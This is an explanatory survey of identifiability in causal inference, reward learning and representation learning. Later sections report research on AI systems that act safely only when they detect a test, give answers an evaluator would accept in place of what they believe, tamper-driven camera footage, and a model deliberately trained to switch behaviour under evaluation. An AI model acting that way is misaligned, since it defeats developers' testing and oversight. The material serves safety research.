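| Prior over the equations | Adjust for nothing | Adjust for Z₁ | Adjust for Z₁ and Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued variables with random probabilities | 0.0444 | 0.0443 | 0.0425 |
| Random neural networks with normal noise | 0.9024 | 0.9588 | 0.9218 |

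Bynum and colleagues conclude that adjusting for both variables is best under the first prior, where it beats adjusting for nothing by 4%, and that adjusting for nothing is best under the second, where it beats adjusting for both by 2%. These differences are small. If the errors are roughly normal, 1,000 test datasets determine each figure in the table only to within about 2%, and training adds more randomness. The paper gives no margins of error. The comparison is more precise than this suggests if all three options were tested on the same datasets, but repeated training runs would be needed to show that the ranking is stable. The experiment is more convincing as an example of how to use the method than as evidence about which variables to adjust for.

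### Combining observations with an experiment

In the second experiment, a hidden confounder of adjustable strength affects both a treatment T and an outcome Y. Some records come from passive observation, and the rest come from an experiment that sets T at random between −1 and 1. The target is the average effect on Y of raising everyone's T by one unit from its natural level.

Adding experimental records raised R² sharply, especially when confounding was strong. But when all the records were experimental, R² fell below its value with no experimental records. Bynum and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the treatment levels in the experiment and in the target. For example, someone with a natural level of 0.8 would move to 1.8, which is outside the range the experiment covers. Experimental records alone also don't show people's natural levels.

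This is useful for planning a study, because it suggests which mixture of data to collect. The ID algorithm can't help with this, because its output doesn't depend on the number of records of each kind. But the best mixture is specific to this prior, in which random neural networks generate both T and Y.

### Average and individual effects

The third experiment compares two targets in a model without confounding. A coin toss decides who gets the treatment T, and the outcome is

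Y = β₁X + β₂T + β₃XT + β₄UT + noise,

where X is observed and U is a hidden trait that changes how strongly a person responds. The average effect for people with a given X is β₂ + β₃X when U averages zero. The individual effect also includes β₄U. Each dataset has 100 records.

In some settings, Bynum and colleagues paired each observed record with one showing the opposite treatment. In an interventional pair, the second record has the same X but a new U and new noise, like a different person of the same age. In a counterfactual pair, the second record keeps X, U and the noise, as if the same person had received the other treatment. Combining four mixtures of data, two targets and two noise levels gave 16 settings.

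The network recovered average effects in every setting, even without pairs, though pairs of either kind helped when the outcome was noisy. It recovered individual effects only with counterfactual pairs, and then it did equally well with and without noise. A counterfactual pair gives the same person's outcomes with and without treatment, so subtracting one from the other gives the individual effect and cancels any noise common to both. For example, if the outcome is 7 with treatment and 4 without, the effect is 3. Interventional pairs did not help with individual effects because their two outcomes involve different values of U. Real studies almost never contain counterfactual pairs, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment at the same moment.

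The conclusion that individual effects require counterfactual data is too strong for the settings without noise. Without noise, an untreated person's outcome is exactly β₁X, so a single untreated record with nonzero X is enough to calculate β₁. A treated person's effect is then Y − β₁X. An estimator that uses the person's own treatment and outcome could get about half of the individual effects exactly right from ordinary records. The conclusion does hold for untreated people, because their outcomes contain no information about U.

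The network's design mattered as much as the data. With counterfactual pairs and noisy outcomes, the attention design reached an R² of 0.8931, while the averaging design reached only 0.4701. Bynum and colleagues explain that only the attention design learned to match individual records.

A rough calculation supports this. If U has variance 1, the three terms of the individual effect have variances of 3, 4/9 and 3 across models drawn from the prior. The first two terms make up the average effect for a given X. An estimator that got this average exactly right but ignored U would therefore have an R² of 3.44/6.44, or 0.53, on individual effects. The averaging design had an R² of 0.47, about what one would expect from a network that never matched a pair.

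### When more data makes the estimates worse

Increasing the datasets from 100 to 1,000 records left estimates of average effects as good or better, but could make estimates of individual effects substantially worse. It would be very strange if this reflected a loss of information, because an estimator can always discard 900 of the 1,000 records, keeping those of the person in question and their counterfactual partner, and proceed as it would have with 100. The best achievable success rate therefore can't fall as the dataset grows.

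The fall must come from the estimators available to the search or from how well it trained them. Plausible causes are that the network had to find one matching record among ten times as many, that the number of training datasets stayed at 10,000, and that the attention design passed its records through 32 learned summary vectors regardless of the dataset's size. Bynum and colleagues did not vary these separately, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

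Looking up the record with the same X and the opposite treatment, then subtracting the outcomes, would have avoided the problem. A person and their counterfactual partner have exactly the same X, and because X is continuous, nobody else is likely to share it. Whenever the partner's record is present, this simple rule gives the individual effect exactly, for any number of records and any amount of noise.

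Bynum and colleagues accept that results depend on the network and the sample size in this way, and summarize their position as "conditional really does mean conditional". They regard dependence on a particular search as a core part of the concept because they want to tell investigators what they can achieve with the methods they have. This aim is reasonable, but it creates an ambiguity. The formal definition requires only that a good estimator exist in H, whereas the description of the framework also makes the answer conditional on the search procedure. When training fails, H may still contain a good estimator that the search did not find.

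A successful search is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. A network that passes the test is itself the estimator that the definition requires, and checking it on fresh simulated datasets leaves little doubt about identifiability under that prior. Failure shows only that one design, trained in one way, did not work. An investigator who had tried only the averaging design might have concluded that individual effects could not be recovered, even though subtraction recovers them.

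Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) reported something similar with a different network in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, which studied transformers trained on simulated datasets in much the same way. They tracked the product of the error in the predicted outcomes, the error in the estimated chance of treatment, and √n, where n is the number of records. This product must shrink to zero for their statistical guarantee to hold. It fell as datasets grew but rose again beyond about 5,000 records. They attribute the rise to the network's poor handling of people whose chance of treatment was near 0 or 1. Because the product includes √n, it can rise even while the errors shrink, if they shrink too slowly. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of deterioration than the fall in the estimates of individual effects.

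### How much depends on the prior

The two coin models for the bow graph produce the same data, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9 in model A, where X affects Y, and 0.5 in model B, where a hidden coin affects both. If the prior probability of model A is 97%, an estimator that always answers 0.9 is exactly right 97% of the time. The effect is then ε-δ-identifiable for δ = 0.05 and any ε, even though the data cannot distinguish the models. A critic who thought model B likely would have no reason to accept the result.

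Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, defend the traditional separation of identification from estimation. They argue that an investigator should first use knowledge of the subject to establish that the effect is identifiable, for instance that a variable is a valid instrument. The investigator should then estimate the effect with a network trained on a prior restricted to models that satisfy the identifying assumptions.

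They support this with a theorem. Under certain conditions, if a prior gives any weight to models that violate the identifying assumptions, the estimates don't always converge to the true effect, however much data there is. The exception is when the errors from those models happen to cancel. In the coin example, averaging over the two models gives 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.888, and more data won't change this estimate because they don't change the odds between the models. Even if model A is true, the estimate is 0.012 too low.

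An investigator who can accept an error of 0.02 may find that harmless. The disagreement is partly about whether small permanent errors matter and partly about where assumptions should appear. Restricting the prior to model A makes the assumption of no confounding explicit. Giving model A a prior probability of 97% allows for some doubt, but the final probability of identifiability doesn't show how much of it came from that prior.

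Ma and colleagues also compared their network with Do-PFN, an earlier network trained on a mixture of causal settings without regard to identifiability. For back-door adjustment on synthetic data, the average errors were close, at 0.515 for their network and 0.586 for Do-PFN. For front-door adjustment, the errors were 0.847 and 1.274, a larger gap. This fits the argument, but the networks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

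A prior can distort estimates even when the effect is identifiable. Melnychuk and colleagues drew 512 simulated datasets from the prior of each of three such networks. For each dataset, they calculated the gap between the true average effect and the raw difference between treated and untreated people. This gap is 2.5 percentage points in the earlier knee example, where age makes a harmless operation look dangerous. In most of the simulated datasets, it was close to zero. Training on such data builds an assumption of little confounding into the network, so its estimates can be biased when confounding is strong.

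A large enough dataset may outweigh the prior, but Melnychuk and colleagues show that the prior's influence can fade too slowly for the network's uncertainty ranges to match those of standard methods. They propose a correction that uses the estimated chance of treatment, as some standard estimators do. Bynum and colleagues use quantiles that come from the same kind of training, so their estimated probabilities of identifiability could have this problem too.

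### Searching for two models that disagree

A search can also look for evidence that a quantity is not identifiable. The simulation-based test of Witty, Jensen and Mansinghka (2021), in *SBI*, does this for causal models that an investigator has written as a computer program with a prior. It draws a model from the prior, simulates a dataset, and then adjusts two candidate models at once to maximize

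log-likelihood of model 1 + log-likelihood of model 2 + λ × |effect in model 1 − effect in model 2|.

The last term pushes the two effects apart, with a strength set by λ, while the likelihoods keep both models close to the data. If the two models fit equally well but give clearly different effects, the effect is not identifiable. If the two effects remain close despite the last term, the effect is probably identifiable.

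The underlying definition also uses a prior and a tolerance. An effect passes if, for at least a chosen share of models drawn from the prior, the posterior probability (the probability given the data) that the effect is within the tolerance of its true value approaches 1 as the data grow without limit. The faulty thermometer fails this test at a tolerance of 0.2 because that probability never exceeds 95.6%, however many readings there are. But it passes the test of Bynum and colleagues for δ = 0.05 because their definition does not require certainty.

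Witty and colleagues tested their method on seven research designs, once with linear equations and once with Gaussian processes, which allow flexible smooth curves. They drew 100 models per design and simulated 50 datasets of 1,000 records from each. With a tolerance of 0.1, the method classified all 14 cases correctly. The table shows the average gap between the two effects for five of the designs.

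| Design | Linear equations | Gaussian processes |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Instrumental variable | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hidden confounder shared within groups | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Treatment decided by a cutoff | 0.00 | 1.1 |

In the last two designs, identifiability depends on information that a graph leaves out. If students in the same school share a hidden confounder, comparing students within each school removes its influence, and the effect is identifiable. In the cutoff design, everyone above a cutoff on an observed variable gets the treatment and nobody below it does, which violates positivity. The effect is still identifiable if the relationships are linear, because straight lines can be extended past the cutoff. Flexible curves are unconstrained there, and the method found pairs of models with very different effects.

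The perfect score is slightly less impressive than it sounds because nobody had a proof for some of the Gaussian-process designs, so Witty and colleagues compared those results with widely held intuition. Their theorems assume that the search finds the best possible pair of models, which gradient methods don't guarantee. In the linear instrumental-variable design, 14 of the 5,000 searches ended with a gap above the tolerance even though the effect is identifiable. These searches didn't change the answer because a statistical test combined many runs.

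A neural causal model is an SCM whose equations are neural networks. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues use these models to search for disagreement without a prior over models. They prove that almost any SCM has a neural counterpart that reproduces its observational data perfectly but predicts the wrong results for interventions, so a flexible network does not solve the identification problem by itself. The investigator must therefore supply a causal graph, which determines each network's inputs and which networks share hidden noise.

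With that restriction, Xia and colleagues prove that an effect is identifiable among neural causal models exactly when it is identifiable from the graph in Pearl's sense. Their algorithm trains two copies of the model to fit the data, one maximizing the effect and the other minimizing it. If the two effects are equal, the effect is identifiable and that value is the estimate.

Because training is imperfect, they treated a gap below a small threshold, such as 0.03, as equality. They tested eight graphs, four with identifiable effects (including the front-door and napkin graphs) and four without (including the bow graph). In the unidentifiable cases, the gap grew quickly and stayed large. In the identifiable cases, it shrank slowly over 3,000 rounds of training, so stopping early could make an identifiable effect look unidentifiable.

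Both of these methods can also make the opposite error and miss a pair of disagreeing models that exists. They are most reliable when they find a pair that fits the data equally well but disagrees about the effect, which is direct evidence against identifiability. The search of Bynum and colleagues is most reliable when it finds an estimator that works. An investigator could run both kinds of search on the same prior. For the faulty thermometer, the search for disagreeing models would find two temperatures that explain the readings equally well, and the search for an estimator would find one that is usually within 0.2 degrees.

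When a graph is the only assumption, neither kind of search is necessary. Witty and colleagues recommend symbolic methods such as do-calculus wherever they apply, because these are fast and have stronger guarantees.

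## Inferring a system's goals and beliefs from its behaviour

Identifiability also limits what people can learn about an AI system by watching it. The observable data are the system's actions in each situation. The target quantity may be the goal behind those actions, what the system's internal model of the world represents as true, or whether the system would behave as its developers intend in untested situations. Two systems are observationally equivalent if they act alike in every situation where anyone observes them.

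### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers often represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every step a system can take. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if it maximizes the expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can have the same optimal policy.

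Suppose a delivery robot is always at either a depot or a shop, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. We see it leave the depot at once and then remain at the shop. If γ = 0.5, each of these four reward functions makes that policy optimal:

| Step | Reward for staying at the shop | The same reward after shaping | Penalty for starting at the depot | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
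| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Move to the shop | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stay at the shop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the depot | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. We could exclude this reward by assuming that the robot chooses at random among equally good actions. The other three rewards would remain, because the observed policy is the only optimal policy for each of them.

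Potential shaping turns the first reward function into the second. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. In the example, Φ is 0 at the depot and 2 at the shop. Along any route, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount. Shaping therefore never changes which policies are optimal, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

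The depot penalty is not a shaped version of the first reward, and it implies different behaviour in other environments. If a path opened from the depot to a park with no reward, a robot maximising the first reward would still go to the shop, but under the depot penalty it would do equally well by going to the park.

An agent's mistakes can help to distinguish these rewards. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), where the loss is how much worse the action is than the best one in the long run and β is a positive constant. It therefore usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others. At the shop, the loss from leaving for the depot is 1.5 under the first reward and 0.5 under the depot penalty. If β = 1, the robot stays 82% of the time under the first reward and 62% under the depot penalty. It also stays 82% of the time under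 the shaped reward, so shaping remains undetectable.

### Which ambiguities matter

As with the relabelled groups in a mixture, ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if it doesn't affect the answer the investigator wants. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use this principle to work out which sources of data suit which purposes. For each source, they find the changes to the reward function that leave the data unchanged, then check whether those changes affect the intended use.

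Most sources of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free rankings of outcomes are an exception, because knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not show whether B is better than an even gamble between A and C. Rankings with Boltzmann errors contain more information, since the error rate shows how much better one outcome is than another, but this only holds if the errors have exactly the assumed form.

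Using the reward function in a new environment is much riskier. Suppose a ferry from the depot lands at the shop half of the time and at the park the other half. The robot's choices depend only on the ferry's average reward, so a reward of 4 for landing at the shop and 0 for the park fits its behaviour as well as the reverse. If the ferry later always lands at the park, the first reward function makes the trip worth 0 and the second makes it worth 4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's possible results have changed, the learned reward function may give that action any value. The result holds only if rewards can depend on where an action leads, not just on the current state and action.

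Observing the same agent in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the investigator choose how actions lead to new states. Their algorithm then recovers the reward function as far as is theoretically possible, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that choose randomly, similarly to the Boltzmann model. Observing such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines its reward function up to an added constant.

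Changing the discount factor makes shaping detectable in behaviour because the shaping formula contains γ. With γ = 0.9 instead of 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational robot at the depot would move to the shop 71% of the time under the first reward in the table and 52% under the second.

Computation is not the main obstacle to inferring an agent's reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that, once the investigator picks a convention to remove the remaining ambiguity, standard methods can estimate the policy and then solve a linear equation for the reward. If the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the procedure still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be the agent's.

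### Separating goals from competence

These methods assume that the investigator knows how the agent turns its reward function into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They had human preferences in mind, but their argument applies to any agent whose competence is unknown. It has three premises:

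1. A policy results from a reward function and a planner together. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into actions, including any biases and errors.
2. Every reward function fits every policy if combined with a suitable planner.
3. A preference for simpler explanations does not favour the intended combination.

The second premise is easy to prove, because a planner may ignore its reward function. Three degenerate explanations fit the delivery robot's behaviour perfectly. In one, the planner always goes to the shop and the reward is zero everywhere. In another, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the robot does and 0 for anything else. In the third, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the robot does and 0 for anything else. Observing the robot in more environments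 doesn't help, because the observer is already assumed to know the complete policy.

For the third premise, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no combination of the two can have a much shorter program than the policy does. Each degenerate combination needs only the policy's program and a few extra lines, so its program is close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program, so the same behaviour can be explained about as simply by competent pursuit of a goal as by incompetent pursuit of its opposite.

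Showing only that the degenerate explanations are close to the minimum length leaves a gap in the argument. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a program only 20 bits shorter is about a million times as probable. If the intended combination were the shortest program for the policy, the prior could still favour it strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer than the shortest program, because it must specify the exact strength of every human bias. For instance, it must capture that irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is plausible but unproved. They also show that counting running time as well as program length doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations, since a planner that ignores its reward function takes no longer to run than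 the policy.

Their solution is to add assumptions about what counts as rational, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. But convenient assumptions can be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behaviour are inaccurate in most applications, and investigates how much inaccuracy each can tolerate.

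Knowing how an agent reaches its decisions can also help us infer its goals and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. She makes the same call in both cases, but her reasoning differs.

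### Eliciting latent knowledge

A similar problem arises for beliefs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers an AI model that predicts what cameras will show. A planning program uses it to find actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model's internal state may contain information about the tampering that the footage doesn't reveal. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the model to report such information.

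Suppose developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the model's internal state, and train it on questions whose answers people can check. The reporter could become a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents as true, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would infer from the camera footage. If the graders are right about every training question, both reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. They disagree when someone has tampered with the cameras convincingly, which is when the answer matters most.

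A penalty on computation could determine whether training produces a translator or a simulator. If translation takes 200 units of computation per question and simulating a person's reasoning takes 1,000, the penalty favours the translator. But translation may take more computation as a model grows and represents the world in ways less like our own. If it came to take 5,000 units, the same penalty would favour the simulator. Training might also find an approximation to human judgement that takes little computation and is accurate enough for the training questions. The penalty therefore helps only if translation takes less computation than any imitation of human judgement that is accurate enough for those questions, and this depends on how the model represents the world.

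Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable. In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, and later sees code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

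The first result concerns errors in the training labels. Suppose 1% of the training code contains subtle bugs and the engineer always labels it correct. A system that detects and reports those bugs would match 99% of the labels, while one that predicts the engineer's mistakes would match all of them. In general, if a system can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, the best possible score requires dishonest answers.

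Correct labels remove this incentive but do not guarantee honesty. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour any of the equally successful systems may still produce the simulator. The theorem shows that an honest result isn't certain, but not how likely one is. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, though nobody knows whether they favour honest ones. A penalty on computation would also favour some systems, but Friedl and colleagues set aside differences in computing power, so their theorem doesn't show whether such a penalty would work.

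They also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without this assumption, it's unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something the system's model doesn't represent.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it the quality of each one. Once the model is deployed, developers ask it for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. This training adds information about how answers should change as evaluators improve, but the model must still extrapolate to an evaluator better than any it was trained under.

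### Testing whether a system is aligned

Developers commonly test whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as they intend, by giving it a large set of prompts and checking its responses. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as an identifiability problem with three assumptions:

- The tests cover only a finite part of the situations the system could face.
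- The system's behaviour can depend on a signal that correlates with being tested.
- Among the possible systems are two that behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can distinguish the two systems. This follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so the theorem is interesting only to the extent that the assumption is realistic. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, because two systems can differ on untested prompts even if neither can recognize a test. The signal matters because it allows a system to behave much worse in use than in tests, however many tests the developers run.

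Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but are present only half of the time in use. The first agent always takes the safe path, while the second takes a shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

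If the system can't tell tests from use, a large gap like this becomes impossible. Let I be the mutual information between everything the system observes and whether it is being tested, measured in natural units and with tests and use equally likely. The probability of any kind of behaviour can then differ between tests and use by at most

√(2I).

When I is zero, the system behaves the same on average in testing and in use. Developers who see no failures in 3,000 independent tests can then conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in use is below about 0.1%. They still haven't identified how the system would behave in every situation, because a system that fails once in a million uses would pass all 3,000 tests more than 99% of the time.

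Making I small enough is difficult. It reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when the system can always recognize a test. Even when I is 0.005, less than 1% of that maximum, the bound allows failure rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points.

To show that a real language model can switch behaviour in this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples. It learned to output the label "refuse" when its instructions indicated that it was being evaluated and "comply" when they indicated that it was in use. On new prompts it did so every time, but when the instructions were reworded, it produced the right label only 15.9% of the time. It output "refuse" about as often when the new wording indicated use as when it indicated evaluation. The model had learned to recognize particular phrases, so tests with varied wording would have revealed that its behaviour was unstable.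 Santos-Grueiro trained the switch deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

There is better evidence that language models can recognize tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used models' internal activations to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, was above 0.7 for each of the six models studied. Guessing would score 0.5.

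When asked, models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use in their answers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites a study by Needham and colleagues in which nine leading models classified 1,000 transcripts. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI system carries out tasks. If a model's ratings of tests and of ordinary uses follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.83 means it can recognize 75% of tests while mistaking 25% of ordinary uses for tests. A system with this accuracy that behaved well only when it inferred a test could fail 50 percentage points more often in ordinary use than in tests.

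A model that can recognize a test won't necessarily act differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that this ability and this tendency can differ considerably in openly available models. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers suppressed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

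## Whether learned representations are identifiable

Developers who can inspect a neural network can study its representations as well as its behaviour. The network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes from that input, and developers can examine these numbers to learn what the network has learned. But two networks that make the same predictions can represent the same input by different numbers, so a finding about one network may depend on chance in its training.

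Suppose a network compresses each photograph of a disc on a table into two numbers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of such a representation. It is statistically identifiable if a second network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, would arrive at the same two numbers for each photograph. It is structurally identifiable if those numbers are the disc's horizontal and vertical positions.

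Both definitions allow an error ε and a set H of harmless changes, such as reordering the numbers or rotating them together. Let f and f′ be the representations from any two runs that reach the lowest possible expected loss. The representation is statistically identifiable, up to H and within ε, if some h in H satisfies

|f(x) − h(f′(x))| ≤ ε

for all inputs x, apart from a set of probability zero. It is structurally identifiable if for every such run some h satisfies

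|h(f(x)) − u(x)| ≤ ε,

where u(x) stands for the true factors that generated x. If two runs are each within ε of the truth after a rotation, they are within 2ε of each other after a rotation, so structural identifiability implies the statistical kind. The converse fails. A network that always reported the sum and the difference of the disc's two positions would be perfectly consistent, but it would not report the positions themselves.

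Like Bynum and colleagues' definition, these definitions tolerate some error. However, they assume unlimited data and perfect training, and they allow no probability of failure.

### Why independence is not enough

Many methods try to recover the factors behind unlabeled data by assuming that the factors are independent. The simplest case shows why this can fail. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent standard normal variables, and rotate them by 45 degrees (with a reflection):

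v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2.

The joint density of u₁ and u₂ is proportional to exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so the rotated variables v₁ and v₂ are also independent standard normal variables. Any process that generates images from u₁ and u₂ produces the same distribution of images as one that starts from v₁ and v₂ and rotates them back first, so no number of images is enough to determine which pair is the real one.

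If the factors are not normal and the data are a linear mixture of them, independence is enough to identify them. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are uniform between −1 and 1. When v₁ is at its maximum of √2, both factors must equal 1, so v₂ must be 0. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, and a search for independent variables would reject them. The methods known as independent component analysis (ICA) carry out this search, and they recover the factors of a linear mixture, up to order and scale, if at most one factor is normal.

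When the mixture is nonlinear, independence doesn't identify the sources, whatever their distribution. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear transformations into independent components always exist, but that there are too many to single out the original sources. One construction works on any two continuous variables, such as height and weight. It replaces each person's height with its percentile, and each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two percentiles are independent and uniformly distributed, whatever process produced the original data.

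In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues made the same point about neural networks that aim to "disentangle" the factors behind images. For any independent continuous factors, infinitely many transformations mix all of them and leave the distribution of the data unchanged. For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a standard normal variable, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. This sends (0.84, 0.84) to (0.50, 0.92) and (0.84, 0.16) to (0.92, 0.50). The new variables are still independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones.

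### Ways to recover the factors

Researchers have escaped these results by adding data or assumptions that such transformations don't respect. The rotated normal variables again make the idea visible.

An auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of each observation, can help identify the factors if their distribution changes with it. Suppose the variance of u₁ rises to 4 in a second environment while that of u₂ stays at 1. Then v₁ and v₂ each have variance 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Only the original axes give independent variables in both environments.

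An intervention can do the same with less reliance on independence. If an experimenter holds u₁ at 1, one true factor stops varying, but v₁ and v₂ both continue to vary. Sparsity, meaning that each observation involves only a few factors, also helps. If either u₁ or u₂ is zero in every observation, the data lie on a cross, and one coordinate is always zero only if the coordinate axes align with the cross. These examples rule out only rotations. Ruling out every nonlinear mixture requires more environments or stronger restrictions.

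The number of environments needed usually grows with the number of factors, and photographs or text could have thousands of factors. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, need fewer environments because they try to recover only a few chosen concepts. They define a simple concept, such as the redness of an object, as a weighted sum of the underlying variables. They assume one unfiltered dataset and several others filtered by noisy readings of one or more concepts.

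Filtering identifies a concept through a comparison of frequencies. Let c be an image's redness, and let the noise in the readings be normal with variance 1. Keeping only images with a reading of b multiplies their density by a factor proportional to exp(−(b − c)²/2). If one dataset uses b = 0 and another b = 2, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

−(2 − c)²/2 + c²/2 + constant = 2c + constant.

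The data determine this ratio for every image, however complicated the process that turns redness and everything else into pixels. They therefore determine redness up to a shift, and also up to a scale if the filter values are unknown.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 datasets, including the unfiltered one, are typically enough to identify n concepts. With 5 concepts among 1,000 underlying variables, this means 7 datasets. An earlier proof technique based on auxiliary variables would require 11, and recovering all the underlying variables would take about 1,000. The filters must also vary enough to separate the concepts, so for any two concepts, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second.

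In simulations with 2 to 4 concepts and 3 to 8 underlying variables, the learned concept values matched the true ones with an R² between 0.94 and 0.99. Rajendran and colleagues also used the theory to design a way of steering the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA towards truthful answers. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing method. But they assumed that the model already represented truthfulness as a linear concept, so they didn't test whether it can be identified from ordinary text.

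### Linear identifiability

For the last layer of a language model, there is a statistical result that requires no assumptions about true factors. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), and it has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y (a word or piece of a word). The score of y is the product f(x)·g(y), and its probability is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all tokens y′.

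Let A be any invertible matrix, and write A^(−T) for the inverse of its transpose. Replacing f(x) by Af(x) and g(y) by A^(−T)g(y) changes no score, because

(Af)·(A^(−T)g) = fᵀAᵀA^(−T)g = f·g.

The predictions therefore can't identify f more precisely than up to an invertible linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that they do identify it that precisely under a diversity condition. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, makes the same predictions. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, y and y₀, removes the sum in the denominator and leaves

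f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

If f(x) has M entries, M such pairs of tokens give M equations. Put the differences between the g's in the columns of a matrix L, and those between the g′'s in L′. The equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so

f(x) = L^(−T) L′ᵀ f′(x).

The same matrix relates the two models' representations of every text. The diversity condition is that L and L′ have inverses. This requires at least M + 1 tokens, which a model like GPT-2 easily has. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and M is 768 in its smallest version. A further, trivial freedom is to add the same vector to every g(y), which changes all the scores for a text equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

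Without diversity, two representations that give the same predictions need not be linearly related. If every g(y) has the same third entry, the third entry of f(x) never affects a prediction and can be any function of the text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that even an optimal predictor's representation can vary in directions that have no effect once the output weights are applied.

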